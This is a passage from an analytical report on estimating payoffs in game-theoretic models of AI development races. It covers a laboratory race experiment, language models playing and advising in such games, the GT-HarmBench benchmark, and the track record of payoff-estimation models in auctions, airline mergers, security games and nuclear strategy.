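A hundred points were worth £2. Choosing Unsafe instead of Safe in one round directly added less than 3 pence to a player's earnings, so almost all the money was in the prize.

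The first section gave the payoffs for players who always choose the same action. Given those payoffs, a participant who chooses by expected payoff should stay safe in the 60 percent group only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too. In the 90 percent group, being 3 percent sure is enough (own arithmetic for both figures). If participants chose this way, the two groups should have behaved very differently.

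Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance the hypothesis that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, but they found no significant difference. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Before the race, each participant had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, as a measure of their attitude to risk. This choice did not significantly predict Unsafe play.

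The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. Participants in this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than those in the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group (own arithmetic). The differences between the groups are no longer significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

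The simple calculation above may also be unfair to the participants, because it leaves out better strategies. Against a rival who always develops safely, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice carries a setback risk of only 10 percent, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout (own arithmetic). Some Unsafe play therefore makes sense in every group, but that doesn't explain why it was equally common in the 60 and 90 percent groups.

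### Copying the rival and falling behind

The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The results supported neither registered hypothesis. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so the following findings are exploratory.

The clearest finding is that participants tended to do what their rival had just done. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 70 percent (own arithmetic). The researchers had planned a kind of regression that allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout. In that kind of regression, the association is less than half as strong and just short of significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

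The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants who had just seen both sides play Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were, but this association is statistically significant only when the regression also includes their first-round choice (p = 0.048). In contrast, participants who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead (own calculation from the coefficients). The researchers warn that none of these associations shows what caused a choice. Future studies could test for causation by giving randomly chosen participants a head start.

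The experiment also has no equivalent of c, the cost that both countries bear in the RAND model if either races, because a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. Letting the rival win is therefore completely safe, and in the 90 percent group it can be the best policy. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, staying half a step behind yields about 17 points on average, while matching them yields 7 (own arithmetic).

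### How weak is weak selection?

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after opening with Safe or Unsafe. A player in the model compares its own expected payoff with another player's, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

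The *intensity of selection*, β, plays the same role as the precision in quantal response equilibrium. When β is 2, nearly everyone in the model develops unsafely at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent, and almost nobody does at 90 percent. The model fits the experiment best when β is 0.01 and there is a 5 percent chance of switching strategy at random.

Whether a β of 0.01 is weak depends on the size of the payoffs, which here run to more than 100 points. At that β, a player has a 62 percent chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 points more, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With β at 2, a difference of only 2 points would raise the chance to 98 percent. Counting payoffs in pence instead of points would have doubled them and halved the best-fitting β to 0.005, with no change in anyone's behaviour (own arithmetic).

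So selection is weak in this game, meaning that payoffs have only a loose influence on choices. If β were zero, they would have none, all four strategies would be equally common, and half of all choices in every group would be Unsafe. The observed Unsafe shares of 56 to 64 percent are much closer to that than to the sharp switch predicted when β is 2. A small β fits well partly because it pulls every prediction towards one half, so the fit is only modest support for the four strategies.

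If people respond this weakly to differences of tens of points, payoffs will be hard to infer from behaviour, because very different payoff tables will produce almost the same choices. Executives with billions at stake and a staff of analysts may respond more reliably than people playing for £2, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. The table shows how often each population chose Unsafe. The human figures exclude the first round, and each language model figure comes from only 20 players.

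| Population | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, β = 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it is not a good substitute for them because its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. That move carries 48 percent of the weight in a statistical model that predicts people's choices, but only 7 percent in the same kind of model for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 is close to people on this measure, at 51 percent, but it chose Unsafe less often than they did, only 22 percent of the time in the first five rounds.

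Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This is a sensible response to the payoffs, but people's choices changed much less sharply with risk. A model that plays the game well can therefore predict people's choices poorly.

The language models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of the first five rounds into eleven recurring patterns, leaving out records that fit none of them. People produced all eleven patterns, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

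It is also unclear whether the models could follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story around the game affected its behaviour if P meant safe, but not if Q did. The newer models in the table would probably do better, but the paper reports this test only for Qwen.

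### What does 62 percent mean in GT-HarmBench?

*GT-HarmBench* uses language models as advisers rather than players. In each of its 2,009 scenarios, a model reads about a dilemma and recommends one of two actions. Fifteen models recommended what the benchmark counts as the socially best action in 62 percent of cases.

A language model also created the scenarios. A revised version of the paper, which has 1,535 scenarios and an average of 61 percent, explains how:

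1. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read each entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, and decided which of six game classes might describe it. The instructions told it to "be generous about game fit" and allowed several classes for one risk.
2. For each pair of risk and class, GPT-5.1 wrote a story with whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10, in the order that the class requires.
3. GPT-5.1 graded the scenarios for realism and game structure. Those with at least 8 out of 10 on both stayed in the benchmark.

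Human raters confirmed that the stories GPT-5.1 wrote have the intended structure. Their ratings do not establish the structure of the underlying risk, because the same risk can appear as a prisoner's dilemma in one scenario and as a game of chicken in another.

To calculate the 62 percent, the researchers had each model play against a copy of itself, and counted a success only if the two copies' choices led to the outcome with the highest sum of payoffs. The payoffs can be added only because GPT-5.1 wrote both players' payoffs on one scale. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that always recommended the equilibrium action would score zero. The average score was 44 percent in prisoner's dilemmas, 58 percent in stag hunts, 80 percent in chicken and 100 percent in games where the players' interests do not conflict. If all six classes of game had equal weight, the same behaviour would give an overall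 figure of about 70 percent (own arithmetic).

The 62 percent therefore measures how often models favour the joint interest over their client's, in a mix of games that GPT-5.1 selected. Advice from such models could push a government that consults them towards racing or restraint. The advice would also depend on how the question was worded. When the researchers replaced parts of the stories with explicit payoffs, models chose the equilibrium about 6 percentage points more often and the socially best outcome about 4 points less often.

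### Role-play with experts

Role-play exercises give participants a situation and let them judge what is worth doing. In one of them, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games. It describes races that destabilised the simulated world, international agreements that were reached but were hard to keep robust, and a large role for cybersecurity.

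A modeller can't infer payoffs directly from such a game. Participants play assigned roles, and someone playing the Chinese government may be acting out an American's idea of what China wants. Facilitators decide what happens after each move, so a team may race because of what it thinks the facilitator believes about AI risk. Players also face no real consequences for bold moves, such as losing a job or a war. With only 43 games, the share in which both sides raced would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if someone had recorded every decision (own arithmetic, for a share near one half).

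Role-play is more useful for finding which actions the payoff table should include. If teams keep trying to steal a rival's model or negotiate inspections, a table with only "race" and "hold back" is probably missing important actions.

Organisers could also ask for payoffs directly. At the end of a game, each player could rank the four outcomes of the simple table from their own side's point of view, which would identify the class of game. Questions about gambles, like those von Neumann and Morgenstern used, would then measure the sizes of the payoffs. For example, a player could say what chance of catastrophe would make racing alone as good as mutual restraint. If the players were officials with real responsibility for AI policy, their answers would be some of the most direct evidence available on perceived payoffs. However, the answers would have no consequences for them, and they don't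 make these decisions alone. Whether role-play can forecast decisions is a separate question, since a forecast can be right even if nobody knows the payoffs behind the decision.

### Could a language model stand in for an official?

Officials and executives have little time for experiments, so researchers may have language models play them, usually by describing the person in the prompt. Pham and colleagues tested this method with six descriptions of an executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. A modeller who prompts a model to play a cautious minister is therefore specifying the payoff by hand, in words, because the caution comes from the prompt.

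Earlier models had the opposite fault. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on individual actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' actions.

Before using a language model in place of officials, a researcher would need to compare it with real officials making the same kind of decision. The model would have to match their average choice, the spread of their choices, and their reactions to a rival, and its answers would have to stay consistent when the questions are reworded. Nobody has enough data to make this comparison for the few people who decide whether a leading AI company pauses. Until someone does, researchers should not use simulated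 officials to fill in the numbers in a payoff table. They can still use them to find unclear instructions before an experiment or to suggest actions that a table has left out.

If an AI system will make the decision or advise the person who does, however, the language model is part of what the researcher wants to study. The test should then use the same model version and instructions as the real system, because models from a single company can differ as much as GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano do.

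## How have models with estimated payoffs fared against observed outcomes?

AI competition is too recent for games with estimated payoffs to have a track record there. Researchers in other fields have built such games for decades and have sometimes checked their accuracy. The results range from good estimates of what bidders would pay in an auction to poor forecasts of airfares.

### Auctions in which the values were known

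In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The winner's payoff is the item's value to it minus its bid, but outsiders see only the bid. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005), in *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?*, tested how well structural estimation recovers the values from the bids. They used laboratory auctions, where the true values were known because the experimenters had assigned them.

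Bajari and Hortaçsu estimated bidders' values under four models of behaviour. Two were equilibrium models, one with bidders who care only about average profit (*risk-neutral* bidders) and one with bidders who dislike risk. The third was a model of learning, and the fourth allowed quantal response errors. They found that the model with risk aversion gave reasonable estimates of the true values.

Assuming the wrong model of bidders' behavior can distort the payoffs inferred from their bids. Suppose, for illustration, that three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 30. In equilibrium, risk-neutral bidders would bid two thirds of their value. These bidders dislike risk, so they accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning and bid 80 percent of their value. An analyst who assumes they are risk-neutral will infer values that are 20 percent too high and a profit from winning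 that is twice the real one.

The analyst could not detect this mistake by studying more auctions of the same kind, but could by studying auctions with six bidders. The same people would then bid 91 percent of their values, and the analyst would overestimate those values by only 9 percent. If the items are equally valuable in both kinds of auction, the two estimates should agree, but they do so only if the analyst assumes the right degree of risk aversion (own arithmetic).

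### Predicting a game that has changed

Salz and Vespa (2019), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, also used a laboratory experiment, but they tested whether estimated payoffs can predict behaviour after the rules change. In their game, two firms repeatedly decide whether to be in a market. When both are in, each chooses low or high production and earns A(1 + q) − Bq′, where q is 1 for high production and 0 for low, q′ is the rival's choice, and B is larger than A. Choosing high production always adds A to a firm's own earnings, but both firms earn more if both choose low, so this stage is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that leaves the market receives a random payment, and a firm that returns pays a random fee.

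Salz and Vespa estimated the payoffs assuming that firms respond only to who is currently in the market. This rules out mutual restraint enforced by the threat of punishment, which would have raised profits by 75 to 450 percent in some versions of the game. They then predicted behaviour for other values of A and compared the predictions with how groups played those versions. Many participants tried to hold down production at first, but these attempts soon collapsed, so ignoring them caused only modest errors in most comparisons.

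Participants also entered and left the market less often than the equilibrium predicted. Salz and Vespa report in the version published in 2020 that this inertia can cause large prediction errors. A model of AI developers could fail in the same way if companies are slow to change their plans when payoffs change.

The collapse of restraint is weaker evidence about AI, because the participants could not talk to each other or sign agreements. Salz and Vespa say their results should apply best to firms that do not make illegal agreements, and suggest testing direct communication in future experiments.

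### Airline mergers

A regulator who has to decide whether two airlines may merge needs to predict prices in a market that does not exist yet. *Merger simulation* does this in four steps:

1. Estimate how passengers respond to prices.
2. Assume that each airline sets the price that is best for it given its rivals' prices, and infer the costs that would make the observed prices an equilibrium.
3. Treat the merging airlines as a single owner, which no longer minds if one of them loses passengers to the other.
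4. Calculate the new equilibrium prices.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Peters (2006) simulated the effects of five US airline mergers from the 1980s and compared the predicted prices with those passengers later paid. The standard method did not generally forecast prices accurately. After adding post-merger data to find the source of the errors, Peters concluded that an important part of the gap came from airlines not competing in the way the model assumed. He was more favourable to simulation in the working-paper version, which covered six mergers. There he suggested that simulation could account for a large part of the price changes, and that shifts in costs or in how the airlines competed generally explained most of the rest.

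The analyst uses the assumption about competition twice, first to infer costs and then to forecast prices. Suppose two airlines each sell 100 seats, minus 2 for every dollar of their own fare, plus 1 for every dollar of the rival's fare. Both charge $60, and the data on fares and passengers are the same whether they compete or collude. If they are competing, each must have a cost of $40 per seat, and a merger will raise the fare to $70. If they are already colluding, the cost must be $20, and a merger will change nothing (own arithmetic with invented values).

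Airlines that were not part of the merger can also respond by starting new routes. In *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers*, Li and colleagues (2022) used data from the second quarter of 2006 to estimate a model that allows for this, then applied it to three mergers completed later. A rival that does not already fly a route nonstop probably has a reason, such as high costs, that the analyst can't see. Accounting for these hidden reasons materially changed the predictions. A modeller of AI competition faces the same problem with companies that could train a leading model but have chosen not to.

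Merger simulation has done better in some other markets. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven studied a merger between two sellers of painkillers in Sweden, after which the merged company raised its prices by about 40 percent. In their 2016 article *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, the simulated increase was either about right or moderately too small. The simulation was less accurate about individual companies. It wrongly predicted a larger increase for the smaller seller, and it underestimated how much other companies would raise their prices.

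### Measuring what states want from their alliances

States do not set prices or make bids, so their payoffs have to be estimated from other evidence. In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used alliances. He listed each state's commitments to other states, ranging from a defence pact to no commitment. He assumed that the more closely two states' lists matched, the more each valued the other's policies, and he measured the match with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. He then combined these correlations with the odds of winning, which he estimated from military strength, to calculate each state's expected utility from starting a war.

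Most of the states that started wars between 1816 and 1974 had a positive expected utility by this measure. That supports the theory only weakly, because under the theory a positive value is necessary for war but not sufficient. Many pairs of states with positive values never fought, so the measure could not be used to predict when a war would happen.

The rank correlation can also be misleading, because it can be perfect even when two states have different commitments to every partner. Suppose one state has defence pacts with two partners and a loose understanding with a third, while another state has loose understandings with the first two and nothing with the third. The correlation is 1 because both states rank the three partners in the same order (own example). Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter criticised the measure for this reason in 1999 and proposed one based on the distance between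 the states' lists of commitments. Using either measure means assuming that alliances show what states want, but a state may also sign a pact with a government it dislikes because it fears another state.

In *War and Reason* (1992), Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman used similar utilities in a full game where two states make demands, negotiate, give in or fight. Signorino reanalysed this game in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999). He let states make errors, much as in quantal response equilibrium, so that the payoffs gave a probability for every outcome and he could test the model against observed outcomes. He found at best modest support for it.

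Signorino also showed that an ordinary regression can give misleading results on such data. Suppose a state gains 2 by attacking if its rival gives in, loses 2 if the rival resists, and gets 0 if it does not attack. With a precision of 1, it attacks 83 percent of the time if the chance of resistance is 10 percent, and 17 percent if that chance is 90 percent (own arithmetic with invented values). Anything that makes the rival more willing to resist will therefore reduce attacks, and an analyst whose regression leaves out the rival's decision may attribute the drop to the attacker's preferences.

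Bueno de Mesquita's later forecasting models have a better reputation. Their inputs were experts' estimates of what each person or group wanted, how much influence it had and how much it cared about the issue. Stanley Feder of the Central Intelligence Agency reported in 1995 that about 90 percent of the agency's forecasts with such models had been accurate, and that they were exactly right about twice as often as conventional analysis. Many of these forecasts concerned political decisions within a country, where experts may know the participants well. Outsiders cannot check most of them, because the agency kept them secret.

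### Game theorists as forecasters

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested how well game theorists forecast decisions in real conflicts. He gave them descriptions of six past disputes, disguised where necessary, and lists of possible decisions to choose from. Other people, mostly students, received the same material. Some forecast the decision using their own judgement, while others acted out the dispute in groups, and each group's decision served as its forecast. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the actual decision.

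| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Manufacturer proposes a distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company considers an investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company decides what to do about a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
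| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists' advantage over unaided judgement comes mainly from the drug company case, where only the company's own board was making a decision. On the other five conflicts, their accuracy averaged 28 percent, the same as guessing (the figure for guessing is this report's own calculation). Green suggests that game theorists may do well when decision-makers calculate their own interests and badly when people deal with each other face to face.

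The study tested game theorists' judgement, not models with estimated payoffs. Green wrote to 558 addresses, but only 21 experts sent forecasts, spending about 40 minutes on each conflict. Students rated the experts' descriptions of their methods at an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. Forecasts that showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some experts who declined said that game theory was unsuitable for these conflicts or that the descriptions of the conflicts contained too little information.

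The journal published several replies. Scott Armstrong, who had collected much of the earlier data that Green used, argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the design favoured the game theorists and that role-play's real advantage was probably larger. Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues proposed instead to judge a model by the number of observations of similar behaviour an analyst would need to predict equally well. For example, if results typically vary by 20 points around their average and a model misses that average by 5, the model predicts as well as the average of 16 observations (own arithmetic with invented values). By this standard, even a crude model could be useful where observations are scarce, as they are for AI, but calculating its score still requires some observations.

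Green answered his critics in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) and maintained that role-play was the better method. He then tested whether his earlier choice of conflicts had put the game theorists at a disadvantage by adding three more, including an escalating international one, in *Further evidence on game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement* (2004). Across eight conflicts, the game theorists were right 31 percent of the time, students using their own judgement 32 percent, and role-players 62 percent.

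Although role-players were given no numbers for what each side wanted, they forecast better than people trained to reason about payoffs. However, the sample was only eight conflicts, most of them disputes over money or business within one country. Students can also learn enough about a pay dispute from a few pages to act it out convincingly, which may not be true of a decision to pause training an AI model.

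### Airport patrols and poachers

*Security games* are among the few games with estimated payoffs that organisations have used for everyday decisions. In these games, a defender with too few patrols to cover every target chooses a random schedule, and an attacker studies the schedule before choosing a target. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the ARMOR program to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols in this way. Security experts supplied the payoffs by estimating how much each successful or failed attack would matter to each side.

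Suppose the police have one patrol and lose 6 from a successful attack at terminal 1, 3 from one at terminal 2, and nothing from an attack that meets the patrol. If they believe the attacker gains exactly what they lose, they should cover terminal 1 two thirds of the time and terminal 2 the rest. The attacker then expects to gain 2 at either terminal. If the attacker actually values a success at terminal 2 at 4, it will always attack there, so the model's prediction is wrong. The police still lose only 2 on average, because their schedule limits their average loss to 2 at either terminal. Had they known the attacker's true payoffs, they could have reduced it to about 1.8 (own arithmetic with invented values).

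Defenders can therefore get good advice from a security game even if its forecasts of the attacker are poor. The same approach is less helpful in AI competition, because developers can gain from cooperating. In the earlier RAND examples with an added risk of 5 or 7 percent, a country limits its worst possible result by racing. At 7 percent, a country that raced for this reason would give up the better equilibrium in which both hold back.

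Attacks on airports are too rare to learn from them how attackers choose targets, so researchers asked volunteers to play the attacker in simple games. The volunteers did not always choose the target with the highest expected payoff, and quantal response models predicted their choices better than models that assumed they would. Some later versions also allowed for attackers giving too much weight to the patrols and too little to the reward.

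Wildlife protection provided better data, because poachers set snares often and rangers record the ones they find. Researchers fitted models to years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They then sent rangers to areas with high and low predicted risk without telling them the predictions, and the rangers found more signs of poaching in the high-risk areas. The records are incomplete, since rangers find only some of the snares and only where they patrol.

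As the records grew, models that predicted poaching directly from past patrols, terrain and distances outperformed models that estimated poachers' payoffs. An analyst who only needs to know where the next snares will be may not need payoffs, but they are useful for predicting how poachers would respond to a kind of patrol that nobody has tried.

### Do these conditions hold for AI?

The laboratory auctions offered the most favorable conditions: bidders made many similar decisions under fixed rules, the experimenters knew the stakes, and the analysts could compare their estimates with the true values. In the merger studies, prices were measurable and researchers could compare simulated forecasts with later prices, but errors grew when firms changed how they competed. Researchers modeling poaching had no direct measure of what poachers gained and relied on many repeated decisions with visible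 results.

| Condition | AI developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated decisions | Many on prices and releases, few on pauses or safety rules | Few, in different circumstances each time |
| Measurable stakes | Revenue and costs, but not the value of leading or the loss in a catastrophe | Part of the economic gain, but not security |
| Stable rules | No: products and revenue change within months | No: technology and governments change |
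| Outcomes to check | Prices, use and releases, but not secret training | Laws and treaties, but not secret projects |

The market for AI models comes closest to meeting all four conditions. An analyst could use the OpenRouter data to predict how a price cut or a new release will affect the use of competing models, publish the prediction in advance and check it a few weeks later. Repeated failures would show that the market part of any larger model of the race needed work. Successful predictions would support that part for the next release or two, but they would not test how much a company values being first to AGI or how much risk it would accept to get there.

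For states, the CIA's experience suggests asking experts about the people and groups involved in a decision, then forecasting narrower questions than whether a country will race. For instance, an analyst could forecast whether a government will loosen its export controls on AI chips within six months. The outcome would be known soon enough to check the experts' inputs. It would be much weaker evidence of how the same government would act if it believed its rival was about to build AGI, because no state has yet faced that decision.

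## How much grounding does each kind of equilibrium claim need?

Games with estimated payoffs have a mixed record as forecasts, and nobody has yet tested one on AI competition. This is a serious problem for a prediction that two governments will race, but it matters much less for an argument that two cautious governments could end up racing. Some papers on AI competition make both kinds of claim.

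### Five kinds of claim

The RAND paper by Abraham and colleagues contains an example of each kind.

| Claim | Example | Evidence about payoffs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome is possible | Two countries "can end up stuck" in a race although both would gain by slowing down together | One set of payoffs that real countries could have |
| An outcome follows if a condition holds | "If the rewards are higher, competition prevails." | None, but it needs a proof |
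| A real situation belongs to a game class | The title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* | How each real player ranks the outcomes |
| Actors will behave in a certain way | The United States and China "will prioritize acceleration over risk mitigation" | The ranking, often the sizes, and evidence of how such players choose |
| A policy should be adopted | Verification "can increase the chance that cooperation can be sustained" | How the policy changes the payoffs, and what happens if the estimates are wrong |

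A single example with invented numbers can show that an outcome is possible. That is enough to refute the claim that two governments will always achieve mutual restraint if both prefer it.

A conditional claim needs no payoff data. The RAND algebra proves that racing is dominant whenever the first-mover margin is larger than c, and this is true whatever any government wants. But applying the result to a real government requires knowing whether its margin is larger than c.

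Classifying a real situation requires knowing how each player ranks the outcomes. Because the outcomes are risky, the modeller usually needs the sizes of the payoffs to work out that ranking. In their text, Abraham and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma if both countries believe that the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks, but their title leaves out this condition.

Even a correct classification doesn't establish how the players will behave. Rubinstein (2006) asked the invited audiences of a public lecture at nine universities to imagine a game in which two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named more also pays $5 to the other. Each player does best by naming slightly less than the rival, so the only equilibrium is $180 each. Only 13 percent of respondents chose $180, and 56 percent chose $300. Against a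 randomly chosen respondent, a player who named $180 would have received about $184, and one who named $300 would have received more than $260 (own arithmetic). The stakes were hypothetical, and some respondents may have cared about more than the money. But an analyst who predicted the equilibrium from the stated payoffs would have been wrong about most respondents.

Anatol Rapoport (1992) argues in *Game Theory Defined* that a theory of rational choice can prescribe a decision once someone has defined "rational", but that its results do not carry over to predictions of what people will decide. That seems too strict for auctions, where equilibrium models have sometimes worked well, but it is a fair warning about governments facing a decision that no government has faced before.

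A policy recommendation also requires deciding whose interests the policy should serve. It can still need less evidence about payoffs than a prediction does, because some policies are worth adopting in several different games.

### In defence of invented payoffs

Economists have long built models on assumptions they know to be false. *Economic Models* (Gibbard and Varian, 1978) describes a model as a story with a specified structure. A story about "two countries" is neither true nor false. It becomes a claim about the world only when someone names the countries, and Gibbard and Varian call the result an *applied model*.

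Gibbard and Varian distinguish between applying a model as an *approximation*, which is meant to be close to the truth, and as a *caricature*, which deliberately distorts reality to bring out one feature of it. Their examples of caricature include Michael Spence's model of the job market, which assumes that education does nothing for a worker's productivity. Spence did not believe this. He assumed it to isolate another effect, in which employers treat a degree as a sign of ability that the student already had.

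By this standard, nobody should criticise the RAND table just because real governments have more than two options. Gibbard and Varian propose testing a caricature by checking whether its conclusions survive when the modeller distorts reality in a different way. The models of AI competition described earlier give mixed results. Mutual restraint becomes easier to sustain as the expected harm grows in the RAND model, in Fudenberg and Koh's and in Roussel and colleagues', although the three represent the danger quite differently. It does not in Tan's model, where the rival deploys anyway. The conclusion that racing is the best reply to racing is more fragile, since it can fail when a second racer adds to the danger.

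In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) thinks this test is useful but insufficient, because a modeller who compares models only with other models never connects them to the real world. His main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling told readers to scatter two kinds of coin over a grid of 64 squares, leaving some empty. A coin stays where it is if enough of its neighbours, for example at least a third, are of its own kind. Otherwise, the reader moves it to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, and repeats this until no coin has to move. Sharply separated neighbourhoods form even though the rule doesn't require them.

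Schelling's model of coins on a grid proves that mild preferences *could* produce segregation. His readers usually conclude that mild preferences help to produce it in real cities, which doesn't follow deductively from the model. Sugden argues that this step is an induction, like expecting Cleveland to be segregated after seeing that Baltimore and Philadelphia are. He thinks the induction is more reasonable the more easily we can imagine the model's world being real, and he compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but could have.

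Sugden regards many of a modeller's specific numbers as harmless, like the age and home town a novelist has to give a character. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, for example, buyers value every car at exactly 50 percent more than sellers do, but the argument would work with other figures. Some invented payoffs in AI models are also harmless. Doubling the prize in Han and colleagues' race model moved none of the boundaries between outcomes. But other invented payoffs determine the class of game, as when a modeller sets the RAND margin at 12 and c at 10.

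AI modellers also lack comparison cases. An economist who doubts Schelling's segregation mechanism can test it against another city, such as Cleveland, but no two countries have yet completed a race to AGI. Abraham and colleagues point to nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for restraint. Both are real cases, but governments did not also expect those weapons to transform their economies.

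Rubinstein defends invented models by claiming less for them. He sees little difference between a model and a fable. A fable leaves out the distracting details of life, and its reader may return to reality with a useful argument or even sound advice. But he writes that economic models are "not meant to be testable", and that very few of them can support serious advice. He refused to help plan political negotiations, although bargaining theory was one of his specialities.

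A modeller who calls the payoffs a fable when asked where they came from can reasonably use them to support a claim about what is possible, but not to tell a government what to do.

### When illustrations become findings

Game theorists argued about this during the Cold War. RAND began studying game theory partly for its use in nuclear strategy, and two of its researchers, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae 2015) says nuclear security was the first concrete problem to which theorists applied the dilemma. When strategists began using such models more widely, some of the strongest objections came from game theorists. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare 2017) names Rapoport and Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory.

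The New York Review of Books reported in 1970 that Rapoport's main complaint was that strategists had put the conflict in the wrong class of game. They treated it as *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss, which leaves nothing to negotiate about. If both sides would lose from a nuclear war, the game is not zero-sum, and calculating the payoffs in a zero-sum table more carefully would not have corrected the mistake. Rapoport also thought that game theory had insurmountable limitations as a guide to rational decisions in conflicts, but he still saw a use for it. *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory*, his 1962 article in Scientific American, presents it as a way to learn what solving a conflict rationally would require.

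The warning about numbers in the 1970 review comes from the reviewer, who says that readers may forget how rough an estimate was when they see an exact result, "numbers being precise regardless of the confusion and vagueness from which they emerge". *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* makes the related complaint that nobody could replicate the analysis of Herman Kahn, the best-known of the nuclear strategists, because he followed no apparent principle in choosing his data.

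These criticisms do not prove that readers mistake illustrations for findings, but Rubinstein has some experimental evidence for a closely related effect. He asked students to imagine that they were vice president of a company with 196 temporary workers and falling profits, and to recommend how many workers to keep. He randomly assigned them to see either a table of expected profit at several staffing levels, with the maximum at 100 workers, or a formula that gave nearly the same figures. Among mathematics students who saw the table, 16 percent chose the most profitable number. In each of the four groups that saw the formula, including mathematics students, around 75 percent did. Many of them knew that they were trading jobs for profit, but they still maximised the formula, which included only profit.

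A minister who reads a payoff table may react in the same way to whatever it leaves out. Amadae's account of the prisoner's dilemma suggests one such omission. It describes a prisoner who would gladly stay silent if he could be sure that his partner would too, even though confessing would then set him free. This preference makes his payoffs those of a stag hunt, although his possible prison sentences are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Game theory can represent him well if the modeller asks what he wants instead of copying the prison sentences into the table. A modeller who fills in a government's payoffs from economic forecasts alone makes the same mistake.

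### Is the RAND model "mathematically neutral"?

Abraham and colleagues say their "mathematically neutral" model gives policymakers an objective way to discuss the race. The word "neutral" fits the parameter values, which readers can choose for themselves.

The limitations they list make it hard to call the structure neutral as well. They give eleven, including differing perceptions, private information and additional players, and acknowledge that changing these assumptions may change the game. Their dismissal of chicken depends on one of the listed assumptions, that a second racer adds no danger.

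The modellers also say that the model helps to separate risks that come from the technology itself from risks that cooperation could remove. But in the payoff table, all of c applies when either country races and none of it applies when both hold back, so the modellers made this division themselves when they wrote down the payoffs. If AGI would be nearly as dangerous at the safer pace, c is small even if the total danger is large, and agreeing to hold back would remove little of that danger.

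"Transparent" would be a better word. Anyone can see each assumption, replace it and calculate the result.

### Acting on a range of payoffs

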